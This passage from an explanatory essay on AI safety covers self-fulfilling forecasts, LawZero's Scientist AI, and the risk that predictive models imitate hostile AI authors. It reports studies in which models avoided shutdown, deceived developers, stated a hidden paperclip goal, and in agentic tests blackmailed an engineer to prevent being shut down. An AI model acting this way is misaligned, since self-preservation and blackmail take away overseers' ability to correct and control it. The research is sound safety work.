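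Heitzig's remedy is a set-valued answer, which lets the forecast account for its own effect. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each prove accurate once announced, but 0.8 is unstable. A forecast slightly below it leads to a success rate lower than the forecast, and one slightly above it leads to a rate higher than the forecast. An oracle that reports only one of these numbers is making a decision about the founder's future that she didn't ask it to make.

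Reporting a set avoids that decision only if the rule permits exactly one set. Requiring only that the resulting probability fall inside the set permits several. The set containing only 0.1 qualifies, as does the set containing only 0.9, so the oracle would still have a choice. The whole range from 0 to 1 always qualifies, because it contains every probability. Heitzig instead requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted the set, or any part of it, as their own belief.

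One can build such a set from the bottom up, starting with the probability of success if the oracle gives no answer. One then works out what would happen if readers believed that figure, adds the result, and repeats this step for every combination of values collected so far until no new values appear. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists.

In the startup example, the chance of success without an answer is 0.4. This is below the threshold of 0.8, so the process drifts downwards, and the smallest set lies between 0.1 and 0.4, which excludes both optimistic outcomes. Heitzig's even-handed version starts with 0.4 and all three self-consistent values, and gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.9.

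This method makes the oracle's answers less precise. The founder learns very little from an interval that wide, and in Heitzig's model of her reaction, her chance of success after hearing it is about 0.41, almost the same as without an answer. The method loses precision only when the forecast affects the outcome. Otherwise, the set shrinks to the usual single number. Someone must still choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one, and Heitzig leaves open which is better. The method also needs estimates of how people would react to answers the oracle never gives, but each announcement shows only how people react to that answer.

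### How Scientist AI separates predicting from choosing

LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, has made the most developed attempt to train a predictor that gains nothing by influencing the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called *Scientist AI*. Its predictor learns to estimate the probabilities that follow from a starting set of beliefs and a fixed body of data, in which developers have separated facts from claims. A separate outer program controls what is released.

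**Answers as interventions.** The predictor treats a released answer as if it had been set from outside. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask how probable the event would be if the system were to output q, even though it may in fact give a different answer. Each such question has a single correct answer, even when the original question has several self-consistent ones. For Heitzig's founder, the predictor would estimate that announcing 0.1 leads to a probability of 0.1, announcing 0.5 leads to about 0.42, and announcing 0.9 leads to 0.9. The predictor reports how people would react, and the outer program chooses which answer to announce.

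In **consequence-invariant training**, no part of the process may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers bring about. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also rules out choosing between versions of a model by their accuracy after release, the kind of selection that led Krueger and colleagues' learners to make their own forecasts easier. Developers may include later events in the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

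Bengio and colleagues also express the idea mathematically. For any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, training should treat a predictor and its relabelled version identically.

A marker that moves one step left or right along a number line illustrates the property. The predictor announces the chance of a step to the right, and any announcement between 1/4 and 3/4 makes itself true. A predictor that favoured position 10 could steer the marker there by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right. But left and right are interchangeable in this world, so an invariant predictor that pulls towards 10 from one side must pull equally towards −10 from the other, and cannot bring the marker to 10 from every starting point. It could still bring the marker to 0, because swapping left and right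 leaves 0 where it is. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the situation has.

An **outer program with written rules** looks for an answer that the predictor would still give after taking its release into account. If there are several, the program chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. In the earlier example of a newspaper whose forecasts can cause a bank run, it could announce 10% instead of 90%. If there are none, it can release the answer that comes closest. The program also withholds any answer that, according to the predictor's forecast, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

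This still leaves a choice among futures, but moves it from a trained network into rules that people can read. Heitzig offers his method as a rule for this step, though it gives a set and the outer program releases a single answer. Whoever writes the criteria must still decide what counts as harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult question and do not try to settle.

### What the safety bound proves

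Their theorem limits the chance that training produces a *dangerous* predictor. A predictor is dangerous if it raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers, even when the outer program withholds risky answers. The proof sorts predictors into bands by training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. For example, if the share is at most one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

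The theorem has a short proof if we assume the second number is finite. It is reassuring only if both numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the starting share is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and severe harm would require it to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000 would make all 10,000. This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in a neural network are often far from independent. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might make all 10,000 errors for that reason. Bengio and colleagues accept in their appendix that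 the argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that many networks share.

Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep the second number small. If the effects of answers don't influence training, then training does not directly favour dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if some feature that lowers the loss were more common in dangerous predictors.

The bound also assumes that the ideal predictor would be safe behind the outer program over a whole series of answers, not just one at a time. It measures harm by the ideal predictor's beliefs, so it doesn't protect against hazards that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't cover unintentional mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. Such an interaction led a pair of counterfactual oracles to produce self-consistent forecasts.

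Bengio and colleagues say invariance is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour, because showing a violation requires finding a relabelling that exposes it. They hope to write a training objective that has the property by construction. They have not yet worked out exactly how the practical ban on learning from consequences relates to the mathematical definition. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among trained models with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that such predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

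Fornasiere and colleagues identify another open problem, which is how to ensure that the predictor answers its "if you were to output q" questions accurately. There are no data on the effects of answers that were never released. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and training on the results, but a predictor would have to generalise a long way from those to a financial market.

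LawZero has so far published mainly a design and a safety argument. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The planned uses include monitoring other AI systems. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes a system that would judge and block models that companies already run. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built.

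## What if the system predicts what a dangerous AI would write?

Even if developers manage to train a predictor that gains nothing by influencing the world, its answers could still do harm. A text predictor writes what some author would have written, and that author may be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as a major obstacle to using language models safely.

One example comes from research on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has worked out about the world, not just what an observer would see. A camera watches a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts the footage. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens that shows an undisturbed vault, the footage looks the same as before, so even a perfect prediction of it doesn't reveal whether the diamond is still there.

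A language model's "camera" is the process that turned events into its training text. People wrote things down, some of their writing reached the internet, and developers collected and filtered it. To predict what this process would record, a model needs some representation of the world that produced the text, including who wrote it and what they knew.

On this account, a prompt is evidence that the camera recorded certain words. *Conditioning* a predictor means giving it such evidence and asking what would most likely accompany or follow it. Suppose the prompt says that a researcher has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him may infer that he went home to his family. If its information includes that he grew up in the Bay Area, it may infer instead that there has been an earthquake.

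Users can condition a predictor only on what could appear in its data, never directly on facts. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). It replied that no single solution exists. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote a report that claimed to present a full solution. The label made a document claiming success more likely, but it did not ensure that the solution was correct.

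### Who would have written this?

An exceptionally strong chess game would most likely have come from human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. Similarly, once AI does a kind of writing better than people, a model asked for outstanding work of that kind will imitate an AI, and that AI may not be safe.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the request. Suppose a user asks for a complete solution to alignment, and the predictor considers two possible authors. One is the human research community. The other is a hostile AI that already exists in secret and wants to mislead whoever reads the document. The predictor gives the hostile AI a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and thinks that such an AI would produce the requested text half the time. If h is the probability that humans would produce it, Bayes' rule gives:

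P(hostile author) = (0.0001 × 0.5) / (0.0001 × 0.5 + 0.9999 × h)

If the chance that humans would produce the text is 1 in 100,000, the chance that its author is hostile is about 83%. If the chance that humans would produce it is 1 in 10, the chance of a hostile author falls to about 0.05%. This difference comes entirely from the difficulty of the request, since the predictor starts with the same probability of hidden AIs in both cases.

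A predictor can imitate a dangerous AI without having any aims of its own. Its training data doesn't have to include a hostile AI's writing, only enough information to predict that such systems could exist and what they might try. The predictor doesn't have to be superhuman either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who does their best to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Nobody should take that person's advice, and hundreds of such people could be a serious danger. A weak model can do less harm because its abilities limit how cunning the imitation can be, but it doesn't take much cunning to deceive a reader who already trusts the answer.

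They offered one early sign that models treat AIs as possible authors. They had GPT-3.5 write an essay on the future of AI and then complete a sentence naming the essay's author, and it answered "an AI writer". Their footnotes weaken the example. OpenAI had already trained that version to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. When they asked for the author at the top of the article instead, it answered "Sophia", so the first answer may have depended on the style of the model's own essay or on the byline coming at the end. They also got different outputs when they later repeated the test. The example is an anecdote about one old model, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

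### Steering the prediction towards human authors

One response is to accept that the author may be hostile and to restrict what it can write. A user could demand a proof that a computer can check, so that a wrong answer fails the check. But people can't state most of what they want from a powerful AI as a theorem. A checker may also have flaws, and a proof can still influence a person who reads it.

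The other remedies are meant to make a hostile author less likely. Users could add reports that chip factories have burned down, or that a solar flare or even a nuclear war has set AI back by decades while some safety researchers kept working. These events don't have to be desirable, because users only want to predict what people would write in such a world. Such reports rule out AIs that somebody might build later, but not one that already exists and can fake the reports.

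Suppose the reports in the invented example describe a disaster that had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, and that humans would then have a 1 in 10 chance of producing the text. The human explanation has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If the hidden AI would fake the reports whenever that helped it, its share rises from 0.05% to almost 5%. Each unlikely detail that a user adds to keep AI out of the story therefore makes the hidden AI a more likely explanation.

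Users could split a project into many small requests, each of which people could plausibly fulfil. They can't safely feed each answer into the next request, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is less plausible as human work than the same research done over a year. The risk also accumulates across separate requests. If each had an independent 0.05% chance of a hostile author, a user could expect one hostile answer in every 2,000.

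**Predicting the past.** Developers could train a model only on text from before powerful AI was plausible, which lowers the prior probability of a hidden one, but they would have to give up all newer data. If they instead trained on everything and asked about an altered past, the training data would contradict the premise. For example, data up to 2022 shows that there was no nuclear war in 2020. If a prompt said that there was, the model might treat the prompt as fiction, or as a record that a powerful AI had tampered with.

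Another option is to remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns that the process collecting its data never picks up such text. Even one AI-written document left in the data would contradict that, and a hostile AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted.

A model might also consider the possibility that its observations come from a simulation. Whoever ran the simulation could then decide what happened next in it, and so what the model should predict. A hostile future AI might run many such simulations to influence the model's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues call this *anthropic capture*. Better prompts can't prevent it, because a simulation could include any observation a user adds. The researchers want a model that considers only the physical process that collected its data, but expect developers would need tools for inspecting a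 network's inner workings to confirm that they had one.

The remaining remedy, and the most modest, is to ask only for work that people could conceivably do. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a model that imitated one good researcher, always well rested and in a good mood, could work indefinitely at the level that person reaches on their best days.

### Safe only where the future was already safe

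Without such remedies, asking a predictor for future safety research is most dangerous when the research is most needed. If hostile AIs are likely to exist in the future, the predictor may return what one of them would write. The request is fairly safe if they are unlikely, but then the research is less needed. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the plain method would do nothing to lower the overall risk. To lower it, the conditioning has to make the system predict a world safer than the one people expect to live in.

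"Conditioning Predictive Models" nevertheless called conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. The paper was comparing it with the alternatives of early 2023, and its argument rested mainly on the simplicity of prediction as a goal. Any capable model needs a detailed picture of the world. Once it has one, "predict what the camera records" takes little more to specify, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes a great deal. When the intended goal is complicated, training may more easily produce a system that has some simpler goal of its own and behaves well only to get through training. If the intended goal is also simple, such a system loses much of its advantage of being easier to produce.

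This is a reasoned guess about training, not an established result. The method's safety also depends on everyone who can prompt the system. Hubinger and colleagues imagine even a member of the careful team asking, out of curiosity, about their future great-grandchildren and receiving a manipulative answer.

### Do today's models still behave like predictors?

Developers now train text predictors further, on example conversations and with reinforcement learning, before releasing them, and the resulting systems often work as agents. Hubinger and colleagues said their remedies would not apply to a model that had stopped being a predictor. They thought it plausible but uncertain that training on human ratings merely conditions the original predictor.

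There is a mathematical reason to think so. Developers often penalize a model during this training for moving away from its original predictions. Korbak and colleagues proved that the ideal result gives each text a new probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reward serving as evidence. Real training departs from the ideal. Models often settle on one successful kind of answer, for instance, when an exact update would keep more variety. And even a perfect update leaves open what the model has concluded. High ratings for helpfulness are evidence that the text comes from a helpful AI, but also that it comes from an AI pretending to be helpful.

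*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes present-day assistants in similar terms. A language model learns to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. This explains some odd results. A model trained to write insecure code without being asked may later say it wants to harm people, apparently because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. The wider change disappears if the training prompts request insecure code, because writing it is then no longer a sign of malice.

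In another test, the experimenters wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reply, with words about hiding a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was to make paperclips. This is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and the model's later training probably didn't encourage it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and in particular whether the underlying network might have aims separate from the character's.

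A more direct test is to change what a model is trained on about AI and see whether its behavior changes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They told each model it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. For two of the mixtures, they wrote documents about AIs in situations like those in one set of questions, and they held back a second set of questions from this writing.

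| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. After further training as assistants, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the bad option 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. The evidence for harm from bad examples is weaker. The extra documents about misbehaving AIs had no effect on the held-back questions, and the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one after the further training. When Tice and colleagues added such documents only near the end of the initial training, some of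 the harm did last. The models were small, were tested only on two-option questions, and did not go through the reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach reasoning.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which larger models from the AI company Anthropic act as agents. In one test, the model learns from emails that its operators plan to shut it down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Older Claude models sometimes used blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude read the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what its original training text led it to expect of an AI in such a story. Nearly all of its safety training had been ordinary chat, so little of it covered this situation. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a different name.

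They then trained a model on fictional stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

We would expect these results if the model predicts how an AI character would act, but they don't establish that it does. The stories also narrated the characters' reasons, so they may have taught the model to reason better about ethics. Conversations in which Claude advised users about dilemmas the users faced worked at least as well, and they contained no stories about AIs under threat. Those conversations could be said to describe a character too, but if the explanation can fit either result, the two results give it little support.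 Kutasov and colleagues say that they don't fully understand why their methods work. The Bayes argument depends on how hard the requested work is, and neither experiment varied that.

The evidence so far suggests that a model's original predictions still affect its behavior in situations that later training barely covered. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes another case, from work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which standard training made a misaligned model behave safely in chat, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks. The paper also cites Evan Hubinger's warning that the problem may get far worse once models see themselves as superhuman AIs, because people have written much darker things about those.

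### Asking whether a claim is true

Scientist AI, the predictor that LawZero is developing, would avoid learning to imitate authors. Bengio and colleagues propose relabeling its text before training. Measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements would be labeled as facts. Nearly everything else would be recorded as a claim that someone made, with the source and date. Such a record can be true even if the claim is false. One of their examples is that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.

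For every recorded claim, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. The claim becomes more probable if its truth would also explain what other sources say and what instruments measured. This gives the predictor practice in judging claims that nobody has recorded as fact. A user could then ask for the probability that a proposed safety method works, instead of asking for the paper its inventor would write. The predictor would treat a hostile AI's essay as evidence about what that AI had said, and would have no reason to continue it in the same voice.

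Bengio and colleagues have specified what the relabelling must achieve but have not yet completed an algorithm that does it. They also assume, without proof, that a predictor can apply the distinction between facts and claims to subjects where it has seen almost only claims. Politics and business are probably like this, and people would want to ask about both. The design also doesn't start from an existing language model, so developers would have to give up the cheapest way to build a capable system.

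The problem of the diamond in the vault is only partly solved. The predictor has to express its reasoning as statements in ordinary language, each with a probability, so people can check it for inconsistencies. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could still hold knowledge that it never expresses in such statements. They also assume that nobody has selected the data to mislead the predictor. They think such an attack would be hard once the text has been relabelled, but their analysis doesn't cover it. The hidden AI in the Bayes example would try this kind of attack by planting misleading text.
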